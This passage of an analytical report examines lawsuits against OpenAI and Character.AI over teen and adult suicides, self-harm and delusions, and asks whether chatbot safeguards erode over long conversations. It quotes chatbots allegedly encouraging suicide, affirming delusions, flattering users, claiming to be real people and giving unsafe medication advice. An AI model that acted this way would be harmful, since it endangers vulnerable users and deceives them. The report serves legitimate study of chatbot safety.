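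Selective posting could also hide a real increase in failures. If ChatGPT's failures rose from 20 to 60 in every 100 replies, but Soelberg posted only the supportive ones, every posted reply would be a failure in both periods. Lawyers who quote only the worst messages hide an increase in the same way.

Access to the chat records varies between the cases. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his devices, and Shamblin's mother recovered her son's account. Brooks could hand over his own transcript, which let Adler check one conversation message by message instead of relying on excerpts chosen by a lawyer. Bereaved relatives without a password may depend on the company they are suing to provide the records.

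A user's copy can have gaps too. OpenAI states that when users delete a chat, it disappears from their account immediately and is scheduled for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company must keep it for legal or security reasons. If a user deletes the conversations in which ChatGPT disagreed with him, the remaining log will look worse than the full one, but it will look better if he deletes the most alarming conversations to hide them from his family. OpenAI may be unable to restore the deleted chats if someone requests them months later.

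Even a complete transcript may omit which version of the model wrote each reply, what the memory feature supplied and whether OpenAI's software flagged the exchange. ChatGPT's own statements can't fill these gaps. It told Brooks that automatic flags had been raised, but it has no access to that information. His lawyers make a related mistake when they cite ChatGPT's list of his symptoms, such as skipped meals, as a sign that OpenAI knew about his condition. The model could produce that list from the conversation without any employee having read it.

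Companies choose excerpts as well. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. In the Soelberg case, OpenAI could in principle release the replies that urged him to get help, if there are any, and keep the rest confidential. A court can prevent this by ordering OpenAI to produce the whole log under a protective order. There is a much larger precedent in the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI, where a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not shown how this put users' privacy at risk. Soelberg's log would be harder to anonymise, because everyone involved already knows whose it is.

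## Garcia and the other suits against Character.AI

On Character.AI, users talk to invented characters, such as a queen from a television series or a therapist, and the software is supposed to stay in role. Three of the lawsuits against its maker, Character Technologies, concern children who told these characters about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Their families mostly allege that the app had no reliable way to respond.

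That allegation is serious, but it is not evidence that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer, because a safeguard can weaken only if it worked to begin with. If an app has no pop-up that refers users to a crisis line, the pop-up is missing regardless of the conversation's length. A record shows erosion only if it includes an adequate early response and a worse later response to a comparable disclosure.

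### Sewell Setzer's ten months on the app

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI on April 14, 2023, two weeks after his 14th birthday. He died by suicide 320 days later, on February 28, 2024. His mother set out the chronology in Garcia (2024), *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*. By May or June 2023 he had become withdrawn and left his school basketball team, and by August he was having serious problems in class. He saw a therapist five times that November and December. The therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder.

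The complaint doesn't give hours or messages per day, but it describes the effects of heavy use: six citations for lateness, a search for old devices when his parents took his phone, and a monthly subscription paid with his snack money. Malay Mail (2025) reports that Garcia found hundreds of exchanges with one character, going back nearly a year. Even 999 exchanges over 320 days would be only about three a day, which does not fit the heavy use the complaint describes. Either an "exchange" here means a whole conversation or the figure covers only part of his use. Garcia recovered only some of his chats, through an iCloud account linked to hers, according to Tech Justice Law's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025).

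Most of his conversations were with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and many were romantic or sexual. He also played roles himself, under names such as Aegon and Daenero. Users can edit a character's replies, and some replies in his chats are marked "edited". Garcia cannot tell whether the originals were more or less harmful. If the model reads the edited text when it writes its next reply, the user has partly steered the conversation, which matters for any study of change over time.

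### How the characters answered him about suicide

Garcia's lawyers write that after Sewell expressed suicidal thoughts to Daenerys, the character brought the subject up "over and over". In one conversation they describe, it asked whether he had a plan, and when he gave a reason for hesitating, it replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* gives a fuller version of the exchange, in which the character also tells him, "Don't talk that way." The character therefore seems to have both discouraged and encouraged him in the same conversation.

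Another passage suggests that Daenerys once asked Sewell to stay alive. He writes, "I won't. Just for you, Dany," promises to keep living, and asks her not to hurt herself "either". The character then asks him to stay faithful to her. This was a crisis response of a kind, but it tied his survival to a fictional romance, and the quoted text did not direct him to anyone who could help.

The public excerpts don't include a date for either conversation. If the plea to stay alive came in the summer and the worse reply in February, that would suggest the chatbot's replies got worse over time, while the reverse order would suggest they improved. Both conversations could also have taken place in the same week.

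Sewell's parents took his phone on February 23 after trouble at school. He found it five days later, on February 28, and had his last exchange with the Daenerys character. He promised to "come home" to her, and the character asked him to do so as soon as possible. When he asked what would happen if he came home right now, it answered, "please do my sweet king." Moments later he fatally injured himself, and he died about an hour afterwards.

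He had tried to reach the app on other devices during those five days, but the complaint does not say whether he succeeded. If he didn't, his last messages followed a break rather than days of continuous use. If he reopened an old chat, the model's input could still have been long, because it could have included some of the earlier messages. His phrase "come home" does not mention death, so a filter for plain statements about suicide could miss it on any day. To recognise the danger, the model would have had to connect the phrase with his earlier disclosures.

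The public excerpt may also omit a clearer warning. In her Senate testimony, Garcia said that her son made other "heartbreaking statements" in his final minutes (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). Her lawyers had reviewed them, but she had not been allowed to see them because the company claimed they were trade secrets. If he openly disclosed his intent in one of those statements, the character failed to respond to a clear warning as well as failing to interpret an ambiguous one.

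Garcia told the senators that the platform "had no mechanisms" to protect her son. Sworn evidence on this point may exist. In a September 2025 filing attached to her testimony, her lawyers cite both founders' depositions to support a sentence that begins "The platform lacked", but the rest is blacked out in the public copy.

The lawyers also tested the app themselves for about two hours in total. They created a character instructed never to kiss anyone, and she kissed the tester after a few exchanges. This rule was written by a user and wasn't one of the company's safeguards, but the test suggests that the app could ignore a restriction almost immediately, without months of prior conversation.

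### Juliana Peralta and the Texas teenager

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died on November 8, 2023, more than three months before Sewell. Her parents sued on September 16, 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1209* describes about three months of daily conversations with Hero, a character based on one from a video game. Juliana was already feeling isolated when she started confiding in it, according to The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025).

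The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) reports that the lawsuit alleges Juliana told the chatbot several times that she planned to kill herself, and that it offered no resources or help. If it offered none even the first time she told it, its responses were inadequate from the start and did not decline from an adequate level.

Her case may nevertheless have the most useful Character.AI record. CBS News reports that its programme *60 Minutes* read more than 300 pages of her conversations with Hero. That is about three pages for each day of use, so one person could read them all in order, mark each mention of suicide, record how Hero answered, and check whether the replies changed between August and November. The published accounts give only totals and a few quotations.

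The Texas suit concerns J.F., an autistic boy who was 15 when he downloaded the app in about April 2023. His mother found it on his phone that November. She sued in December 2024, when he was 17, and later attached the complaint to her Senate testimony, A.F. (2025), *Testimony of A.F*. Her lawyers don't state how many hours a day he used the app, but they write that his parents limited him to two hours of free screen time a day. If he kept to that limit, his use was no heavier than the average for the app's users, which Garcia's lawyers put at two hours a day.

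His mother's lawyers write that J.F. had never hurt himself before using Character.AI. They allege that a character called Shonie raised the subject by claiming to have harmed itself. Another character blamed his parents for his injuries. When he planned to show his parents the injuries so they could help, a character told him they didn't sound like people who would care.

One character responded better, asking J.F. to promise not to hurt himself again and suggesting that he "call a hotline or something" first. The lawyers call the responses "uneven" and attribute this to the product's design. But the differences they describe are between characters, and they do not give the order of the replies in the complaint. A reader who saw the hotline suggestion before the advice against telling his parents might conclude that a safeguard had weakened, when J.F. may simply have switched characters.

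The second child in the Texas suit, B.R., started at nine and allegedly used the app for almost two years, longer than any of the other children. Her lawyers describe sexualised conversations but no disclosure of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so her case has no crisis responses to compare.

| | Sewell Setzer | Juliana Peralta | J.F. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age when use began | 14 | 13 | 15 |
| Span of use | 10½ months | about 3 months | about 7 months |
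| Hours or messages a day | missing | missing | missing |
| Best response to a disclosure | apparently a plea to stay alive, undated | none reported | a suggestion to call a hotline, undated |
| Worst response to a disclosure | dismissed a reason for hesitating, undated | allegedly no help | argued against telling his parents, undated |
| Evidence of erosion | replies cannot be put in order | none alleged | replies differed between characters |

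A.F.'s lawyers say Character.AI introduced basic protections for minors on October 22, 2024, the day Garcia sued. All three children had stopped using the app by then, so they had no such protections that could have weakened over months of conversation.

A few characters discouraged self-harm, so the underlying model may still have had some tendency to do so, and that tendency could have weakened as conversations grew longer. Testing this would require the dated logs, because the lawyers' screenshots are too few and too poorly ordered. A.F.'s lawyers describe their screenshots as "just a fraction" of what the parents found, and write that the company has exclusive possession of the rest.

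### Why a character differs from a general assistant

ChatGPT normally answers as an assistant, and OpenAI says it trained the model to direct people to professional help, so referring someone to a crisis line fits its usual role. A chatbot playing a medieval queen has to break character to do the same. Character Technologies described its characters as designed to "feel alive", according to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*, and the plaintiffs allege that many characters insisted they were real people. On such a product, staying convincingly in character can conflict with responding well to a crisis.

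Character.AI trains the model, but users can also write instructions for it by giving a character a name, description and personality, and by inventing a persona for themselves. Two users who disclose the same thing on the same day may be talking to very different characters. A test of Character.AI would have to keep the character, the model and the wording the same, or a difference between characters could look like an effect of conversation length.

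The fiction also makes disclosures harder to interpret. "I'll die without you" may be part of a love story, a real warning or both. An outsider could easily miss what Sewell's "come home" meant within his romance with Daenerys. An app could reduce this problem with a separate program that reads the user's messages and interrupts the story when it detects danger. If the program judged each message alone, it could work as well late in a conversation as early in one, but it would miss warnings that depend on context.

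For these reasons, a failure rate from Character.AI can't be applied to ChatGPT. Sewell's and J.F.'s records also come from another company's model and date from 2023 and early 2024, before GPT-4o existed. Nor can the Character.AI records rule out that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken over time. Even if Character.AI had no working safeguard, ChatGPT had some that could weaken, because it did refer users such as Adam Raine to help.

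The two products overlap when a general assistant takes on a role. Raine told ChatGPT that he was building a character, and Shamblin spent part of his last night discussing a character with it. Research on how role-play affects safeguards could therefore help explain some ChatGPT conversations, most directly the parts where the user and ChatGPT were telling a story.

### What the May 2025 ruling decided

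Character Technologies and its co-defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. They argued mainly that the characters' words are speech, which users have a constitutional right to receive, and that product liability doesn't apply to the app because it is a service. They could make both arguments without explaining how the characters had answered Sewell.

Conway let most of the claims proceed in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). She agreed that the company could assert its users' free-speech rights, but was "not prepared" to hold that the model's output is speech "at this stage". She also treated the app as a product, but only for claims that arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Her examples of alleged defects include the failure to confirm users' ages and the lack of reporting tools.

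The distinction between defects in the app and expression within it gives plaintiffs a reason to emphasise missing features. A missing age check is easy to describe as a defect. A cruel reply after months of role-play is closer to expression, although a lawyer could argue that a defective design produced it. Complaints that emphasise missing features may therefore contain little about whether replies got worse, even if the logs contain a great deal of evidence about this.

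Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She found that the alleged conduct was not of the kind Florida law requires and that, in any case, it was directed at Sewell rather than his mother. She kept Google in the case, finding that Garcia had adequately alleged that Google knowingly assisted Character Technologies. The founders also remained, but Conway allowed them to renew their objection to her jurisdiction after 90 days of gathering evidence on that issue.

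Conway found only that Garcia had alleged enough to investigate whether the founders were answerable for the company's conduct. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* goes further and states that the ruling "pierced the corporate veil", meaning that it made them answerable. The law professor Eric Goldman is more sceptical about the ruling's importance, and writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that intermediate wins like this one may offer "false hope" for the long-term success of such suits.

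The order's account of Sewell's conversations comes from Garcia's complaint, so it is not a finding about what the characters wrote or whether their replies changed.

### Settlements and new limits

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. The terms of Garcia's settlement are confidential. Discovery had been scheduled to stay open until May 4, 2026, and in September 2025 her lawyers had described it as "far from complete". The case ended before a jury could hear the founders' testimony or see a full log. There was also no finding on whose account was right and no final ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech.

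Part of A.F.'s dispute had already moved out of public view. She testified that the company forced her into private arbitration, citing terms her son supposedly accepted at 15 that capped its liability at $100, and then refused to take part. Arbitration hearings are usually closed, so even a full hearing might have added little to the public record.

Private settlements do not bind the states, and Kentucky sued Character Technologies on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. A state can demand records covering many users, which would be more informative about safeguards than one family's screenshots.

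The company had meanwhile changed the app several times. In July 2024, before Garcia sued, it raised the age rating from 12+ to 17+. By early November, after the suit, it had replaced its disclaimer with a longer one telling users to treat everything a character says as fiction. A.F.'s lawyers write that when a tester asked a character about the new disclaimer, the character insisted that it was a real person. They also cite tests by the news site Futurism in late October 2024, in which testers could often discuss suicide openly without interruption. A suicide-prevention pop-up rarely appeared, and testers could ignore it and carry on.

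These tests show that the pop-up's coverage was poor when it was new. Because they took place within days of the new protections, they cannot show that the pop-up became less effective over months of conversation.

Then, in October 2025, the company announced that it would limit users under 18 to two hours a day of open-ended chat, and later end such chats for them completely. Humanoid Liability, a website about AI lawsuits, says the chats ended in November 2025. The daily limit did not necessarily shorten the text the model processed, since a user could return to the same chat the next day.

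A drop in reports of harm to minors after these changes would not show that long conversations had been weakening safeguards. Ending the chats prevents failures at any point in a conversation, and a daily limit also reduces the total time minors spend chatting.

### The bankruptcy and the chat records

Character Technologies announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. A U.S. bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits against the company, and people with unresolved claims have to seek payment alongside its other creditors. Families who had not settled may therefore find it harder to collect money or obtain evidence from the company. The pause does not automatically cover other defendants such as Google, and a state may be able to continue enforcing its consumer-protection laws.

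TechSpot reported in November 2026 that forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company announced that the service will continue and that user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

That exception keeps a new owner from acquiring children's most private conversations. It also affects the most important records here, because Sewell, Juliana and J.F. all used the app as minors. J.F. is now an adult, and it is unclear how the company classifies his old account. The bankrupt company could keep or delete any data that does not go to the buyer, and it may have little money for storage. A court can order a company to preserve records for pending cases, but such an order may not cover users who have not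 sued.

The families' own copies may not be able to replace the company's. A.F.'s lawyers write that Character.AI chat histories are "notoriously difficult" to download and do not always survive product upgrades. At the time of the complaint, J.F.'s parents had his tablet locked in a safe. He refused to unlock the tablet for them and had said he would destroy it if they gave it back. If the company's copies disappear, the undated screenshots in the complaints may be the only record of some conversations, and no one will be able to put the replies in order.

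## The suits of 2026, including harms alleged after little use

The private suits filed against OpenAI in 2026 include the clearest account so far of good crisis responses followed by bad ones. Plaintiffs in these suits also attribute injuries and deaths to a few conversations or to a piece of medical advice. State attorneys general began suing OpenAI the same year, mainly over what it had told the public about safety.

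### Carrier: good responses, then worse ones

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide on July 2, 2025. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on June 11, 2026. In November 2023 Alice began using ChatGPT, which then ran on the older GPT-3.5 model, for technical questions. In March 2024 she asked it how to deal with suicidal thoughts. According to Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), it advised her to talk to someone she trusted, call a helpline, consider therapy and make a safety plan. When she wrote that she wanted to die, it urged her to call emergency services or a crisis hotline.

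Her lawyers call these replies appropriate. They also accept ChatGPT's reply from January 2025, which encouraged Alice to seek human connection when she wrote after a breakup that she wanted to hurt herself.

By the summer, ChatGPT's replies had changed. On June 1 she wrote that she was "pondering different ways" to kill herself. ChatGPT told her she needed someone to sit with her in the darkness and added, "Let me be that person." About a month later it suggested a crisis line. When she objected that such services call the police or hang up, it replied that it was "not going to push that" and that calling one could feel "downright dangerous" for people like her. On the evening of July 1, when she wrote about another attempt, it gave her a crisis number and told her to reach out to someone. In her last conversation, which began at 3:58 p.m. the next day, it allegedly did not direct her toward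 other people.

Alice stated suicidal thoughts plainly in both March 2024 and June 2025. The responses were good the first time and poor the second, and no other record offers such a close comparison. But different models wrote them, because GPT-4o became her default in May 2024. GPT-4o also wrote the January 2025 reply, which makes that reply a closer comparison with June's. Between January and June, however, OpenAI revised the Model Spec and updated GPT-4o several times, while Alice confided in it more and more. Her lawyers blame the updates. If they are right, someone who sent the same message from a new account in June 2025 would have received a similarly poor reply.

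ChatGPT's replies on July 1 and 2 did not get steadily worse. It stopped giving the crisis line after one objection from Alice, then gave a number again later that day. The evening exchange had its own title, so it was probably a separate chat. If Alice had only just opened that chat, the return of the number would be consistent with safeguards weakening as a session gets longer. It would be equally consistent with her objection having caused ChatGPT to drop the crisis line, since the new chat would not have contained the objection.

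Tech Justice Law counts about 41 occasions between January 2024 and July 2025 when Alice expressed suicidal thoughts, but describes only about a dozen. The lawyers concede that ChatGPT's responses were "on the surface, appropriate at certain points". A list of all the occasions in order, with the reply and model version for each, would show much better whether appropriate responses became rarer. The lawyers also don't say how many hours a day she used ChatGPT or how many messages she sent.

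### Lines: a delusion affirmed at the first mention

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in late March 2025 and sued around the beginning of July 2026. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* summarises his claim as a lack of safeguards. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), his lawyers describe a steep rise in his use but give no message counts. They say he used ChatGPT once or twice a month from August 2023, then several times a week after he bought a subscription in 2024. By March 2025 his use was "incessant" and he was losing sleep.

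On March 1, Lines wrote that he believed he was "the son of man" but could not really accept it, and that he felt lost and alone. ChatGPT suggested that this might be a "spiritual calling". When he worried later in the same conversation that he was "in a crazy delusion", it told him that doubt was part of the journey. So the safeguard failed the first time he disclosed the belief. His lawyers call this confirmation "immediate", but also write that ChatGPT began to confirm his delusions "over time".

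ChatGPT's claims became more extreme, as they had with Allan Brooks. On March 1 it wrote of a possible calling. By March 21 it was writing to Lines as Jesus and promising to come to him "face to face". When he accused it of manipulation the next day, it tried to prove that it was real. His own messages were also changing. On February 10, before his heaviest use, he had a manic episode on a flight that forced the plane to divert, so his illness may have driven some of the later messaging.

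The lawyers allege a clearer decline in ChatGPT's medical advice. In January 2025 it recommended a doctor or dentist when Lines sent a picture of his tongue. They call its later answers irresponsible and write that "at no time" in a series of chats that April did it tell him to seek care. But by their own account, the April 20 reply about a foot problem recommended that he see a practitioner. Their better example is from three days later, when he asked about severe nerve pain and ChatGPT told him that his suffering was "proof of your divinity". The religious story had spread into the answer to an ordinary medical question, and a new user with the same pain would be unlikely to get such a reply. Accumulated interaction could plausibly damage a response in this way, through either the text of a long chat or memory.

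Lawyers in both cases place a harmful reply closer to the crisis in their opening summaries than in their detailed narratives. When Lines wrote that he wanted to come home, ChatGPT answered "Then come". Lines's lawyers list this reply in the summary among the events of March 28, the day of his last pleas for help, but their narrative dates it to March 23. Carrier's lawyers place the reply "maybe this is just the end" hours before Alice's death in the summary, but in the narrative it seems to come more than a day earlier. The summaries therefore suggest a sharper decline at the end than the narratives support.

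### Habib, Hill and Works: from a few conversations to several months

Mathias Habib had used ChatGPT since 2023, mostly for schoolwork and photo captions. According to The San Francisco Focal, his lawyers say the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. ChatGPT allegedly began acting as a philosophy mentor and raised dark existential ideas without being asked. His father counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" in three sessions.

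Habib therefore seems to have used the chatbot lightly, at least in these conversations. How long each session lasted is less certain. An average of about 11 uses of the two words per session suggests more than a quick question and answer, but each session could have lasted twenty minutes or a whole night. Light use overall does not, then, rule out an effect of session length.

In late March 2026 he expressed suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should kill himself. The family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it romanticised death by describing how ancient philosophers had died. These allegations don't rule out that it also offered a helpline. On April 22 he told it that he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it allegedly helped. Recognising the danger in this request did not require memory of the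 March disclosure.

This case is valuable because a defect peculiar to GPT-4o, which could explain most of the earlier cases, is unlikely to explain what happened to Habib. By 2026 GPT-4o was no longer ChatGPT's default model, so he was probably talking to a newer one.

Mariah Hill and Garrett Works sued on the same day as Habib's family. Tech Justice Law writes that ChatGPT manipulated both of them "over the course of several months" and that they developed psychosis but are recovering. Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, while Works wanted an authoritative source of information. In their announcement, the lawyers state how long each of them used ChatGPT but not how heavily, and do not describe how its replies changed.

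### Advice that was wrong when given

Some of the newer suits allege physical harm from medical or drug advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

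Neither claim depends on the conversation having been long. An unsafe schedule for stopping a medication is unsafe even in the first message of a first conversation. Length could still have contributed. If ChatGPT had first told the woman to consult her neurologist and agreed to write a schedule only after many requests, the case would look more like a safeguard that failed as the conversation went on. It is unclear from the short public descriptions whether this happened.

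The family of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, alleges that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a dangerous combination of substances on the day he overdosed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Such advice would have been dangerous even in a first conversation. But the family also alleges that ChatGPT built on earlier conversations instead of answering isolated questions, as Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*. If so, how long he had used ChatGPT may also have mattered.

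None of these accounts describes a person who had barely used ChatGPT and was harmed in a single night. Habib's comes closest, but he had used it for schoolwork for years.

### What eight complaints allege about change over time

The count below covers only the eight complaints examined here that quote or describe a user's conversations in detail, and is not a sample of all suits. Each complaint is classified by how the plaintiffs allege the chatbot responded to the main danger (suicidal thoughts, self-harm or delusions).

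| Allegation | Complaints | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Responses were adequate at first and later got worse | Shamblin, Carrier | 2 |
| Responses were inadequate from the first relevant disclosure, or the safeguard was missing | Raine, Brooks, Irwin, Garcia, Lines | 5 |
| Responses varied, with no order given | A.F. | 1 |

Two of these classifications are debatable. The Raines describe poor responses from the start, but they also allege that OpenAI loosened its rules in February 2025, which implies that later replies were worse. Lines alleges that the medical advice got worse. Counting both as alleging decline would give four complaints that allege decline, three that allege failure from the start and one that gives no order.

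In the two clearest allegations of decline, Zane Shamblin and Alice Carrier each received sound advice from ChatGPT in early 2024, before GPT-4o existed, and harmful replies in the summer of 2025. Lawyers for both families blame OpenAI's changes to the product. The accounts are therefore stronger evidence that ChatGPT's responses got worse between those dates than that long use made them worse.

The five complaints in the middle row are evidence against the idea that safeguards start strong and weaken as the user repeats a disclosure. The length of time someone has used the chatbot could still matter. Lines had used ChatGPT for 18 months before he disclosed his delusion, and Adam Raine had used it for about three months before he mentioned suicide. Either might have received a better answer if he had raised the subject on his first day, but the complaints cannot show this because neither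 did.

Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center worked, separately or together, on at least six of the eight complaints, so the eight are not independent reports. The count also excludes suits known mainly through summaries and news stories, including Habib, Hill and Works. A summary may leave out early replies that the complaint includes. For example, in a complaint filed on April 9, 2026, lawyers allege that GPT-4o fed a 53-year-old entrepreneur's "escalating delusion" about a cure for sleep apnea. That phrase describes his growing belief but leaves unclear whether ChatGPT ever questioned it.

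### What the state suits add

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence, and deceptive and unfair trade practices. A deception claim depends on a difference between what a company tells the public and how its product behaves. Like the families' defect claims, it does not require safeguards to weaken as conversations get longer.

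In Florida's complaint, the state's lawyers write that they have personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements and allege everything else "upon information and belief". They claim that the memory feature draws users "further and further into engagement". This is a claim about why people keep returning over time, which is separate from whether crisis responses get worse. The lawyers also cite a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations for examples of false statements. A collection that large could in principle be used to compare early and late replies, but they don't make that comparison.

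The eight states that sued on October 14 are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix write that these states allege that ChatGPT promoted suicide or failed to discourage it, and encouraged delusions. The states also argue that flattery and imitated emotion build dependency, and that some safeguards are easy to get around, which would be a weakness from the first message. They cite whistleblowers and rushed safety testing before model releases as evidence that OpenAI knew of the dangers.

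Oregon followed on November 17. Its justice department announced a $2.035 billion action accusing OpenAI of endangering children and lying to parents about safety (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). The state wants stronger safeguards as well as damages, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

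None of the state allegations described here rests on investigators' own test conversations or on an internal OpenAI document about long conversations. Such a document would be more informative than another set of excerpts, and so would tests that compared replies to the same disclosure early and late in a conversation.

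## What the cases share, where they differ and what else could explain them

The eight detailed complaints fall into three patterns, based on whether the chatbot offered help, meaning that it referred the user to a crisis line, a professional or another person. Raine counts here as a case where ChatGPT offered help, even though many of its replies were poor from the start.

| Alleged pattern | Complaints |
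|---|---|
| Help offered early, then rarer or absent | Shamblin, Carrier |
| Help offered beside harmful answers | Raine, A.F. |
| No help from the first relevant disclosure onward | Brooks, Irwin, Lines, Garcia |

The Shamblin and Carrier cases broadly match what we would expect if safeguards weaken as conversations get longer, but neither fits exactly. ChatGPT gave both users a crisis number within about a day of their deaths, so the safeguard may have become less reliable, but it had not stopped working entirely.

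A safeguard that failed at a constant rate would produce the mixture of helpful and harmful replies in Raine and A.F., because some replies would succeed and others fail at every stage. The safeguard could still have weakened as the conversations got longer, if the share of harmful replies grew. Brooks, Irwin, Lines and Garcia show no helpful replies early on, so they give no evidence of a decline from helpful to harmful replies.

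Chance can also make safeguards that fail at a constant rate seem to weaken over a conversation. Suppose a chatbot offers help in a random half of its crisis responses, and a complaint quotes four of them. The chance that the two earliest offer help and the two latest do not is 1 in 16. Among eight such complaints, the chance that at least one shows this pattern is about 40 percent (1 − (15/16)⁸).

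The group of cases in which the chatbot offered no help may shrink as more evidence comes out, since plaintiffs have little reason to quote a chatbot's good replies. The Raines' lawyers mention crisis resources only in passing, and it was OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit and the Washington Post's count that showed the extent of the referrals. No comparable counts are public for Brooks, Irwin or Lines.

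Those three cases all concern delusions, which may explain why they fall in the same group. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company extended the self-harm section of its Model Spec on October 27, 2025, to cover signs of delusions and mania. That was months after all three crises, so the safeguard these users needed may not have existed yet.

### Changes in the user and the request

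Another possible explanation is that the chatbot's replies got worse because the user's condition did. If so, they should improve in weeks when the user feels better, however long the conversation has become. If length matters, replies to even mild disclosures should get worse over time. Severity alone does not explain the Raine log, in which ChatGPT gave one of its clearer warnings in response to an overdose.

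Requests also tend to become more specific, as Adam Raine's did in *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*. A tester could send one of the later questions as the first message in a new chat. If the model answers it there too, the failure does not depend on the earlier conversation.

If a model answers a dangerous question late in a long conversation but refuses it in a new one, the earlier messages mattered, but perhaps because of their content rather than their number. A series of small steps can make the last request look like a natural continuation. A tester could replace those steps with the same number of messages about cooking, and if the model still answers the dangerous question, the conversation's length is the more likely cause.

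A fictional frame can also change the request. One test is to keep the whole history but rewrite the final message without the fiction. If the model then refuses, the frame caused the failure. This explanation matters most in Garcia and A.F., where the children were talking to invented characters, and for one exchange in Raine. It explains little about the replies to Alice Carrier and Michael Lines, who wrote plainly about themselves.

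### Changes to GPT-4o

OpenAI was also changing the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. The table combines dates from the release notes, that post, the Raine complaint and OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which the company later updated.

| Date in 2025 | Change | Place in the cases |
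|---|---|---|
| January 29 | GPT-4o update | Between Raine's first disclosure and his attempts |
| February 12 | Model Spec revision | Two months before Raine's death |
| March 27 | GPT-4o update | The day Raine reported an overdose; the day before Lines's last pleas for help |
| April 10 | Memory draws on all past chats for Plus and Pro users | The day before Raine's death |
| April 24–25 | Sycophantic GPT-4o update | Two weeks after Raine's death |
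| April 28–29 | OpenAI restores the earlier version | Just before Brooks's crisis |
| June 3 | Lighter form of the new memory reaches free users | Between Carrier's June and July disclosures |

Because GPT-4o was updated on March 27, different versions may have produced ChatGPT's overdose warning to Adam Raine and its advice about his mother a few hours later. Without a record of which version produced each message, even a comparison within one day may be misleading.

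The April update is the best known of these changes, but it explains less than its reputation suggests. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, adjusted the model's instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began a full rollback the next day. By then Raine had died and Lines had survived his attempt. Brooks's crisis came later, and *Brooks v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2025) mentions the rollback and argues that it did not protect him. The update may have affected Jacob Irwin, whose use was rising that month. Its flattery could also have remained after the rollback in the text of open chats and in saved memories.

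When OpenAI withdrew the update, it restored "an earlier version" of GPT-4o, presumably the one from March 27. If so, Raine was using that version in his last two weeks, and Brooks was using it in May. GPT-4o's tendency to agree with users in crisis would then be older than the withdrawn update, and the rollback would not have fixed it.

The release notes list only one further change to GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August, a May 12 adjustment to its instructions for generating images. Zane Shamblin's disclosures of June 2 and July 25 both came between these two changes. According to *Shamblin v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2026), he also subscribed to ChatGPT Plus, so the broader memory should have reached him before either date. This makes it harder to attribute the worse reply in July to an update and somewhat strengthens the evidence for an effect of span, though that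 evidence is still only one pair of replies.

The notes are also an incomplete guide. They omit the February revision of the Model Spec, and OpenAI conceded in May 2025 that they had included too little detail about what its updates changed. The company tests new versions on a small number of users before releasing them, so two people writing on the same day may be using different models.

If an update caused the harm, replies should change abruptly around its release, for new and old users alike. An effect of conversation length would appear at different dates for different people, depending on how much each had used the chatbot. The alleged changes to OpenAI's self-harm rules, which TIME also quotes, should likewise affect new and old accounts equally once a model follows them.

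### Memory as a rival and as a mechanism

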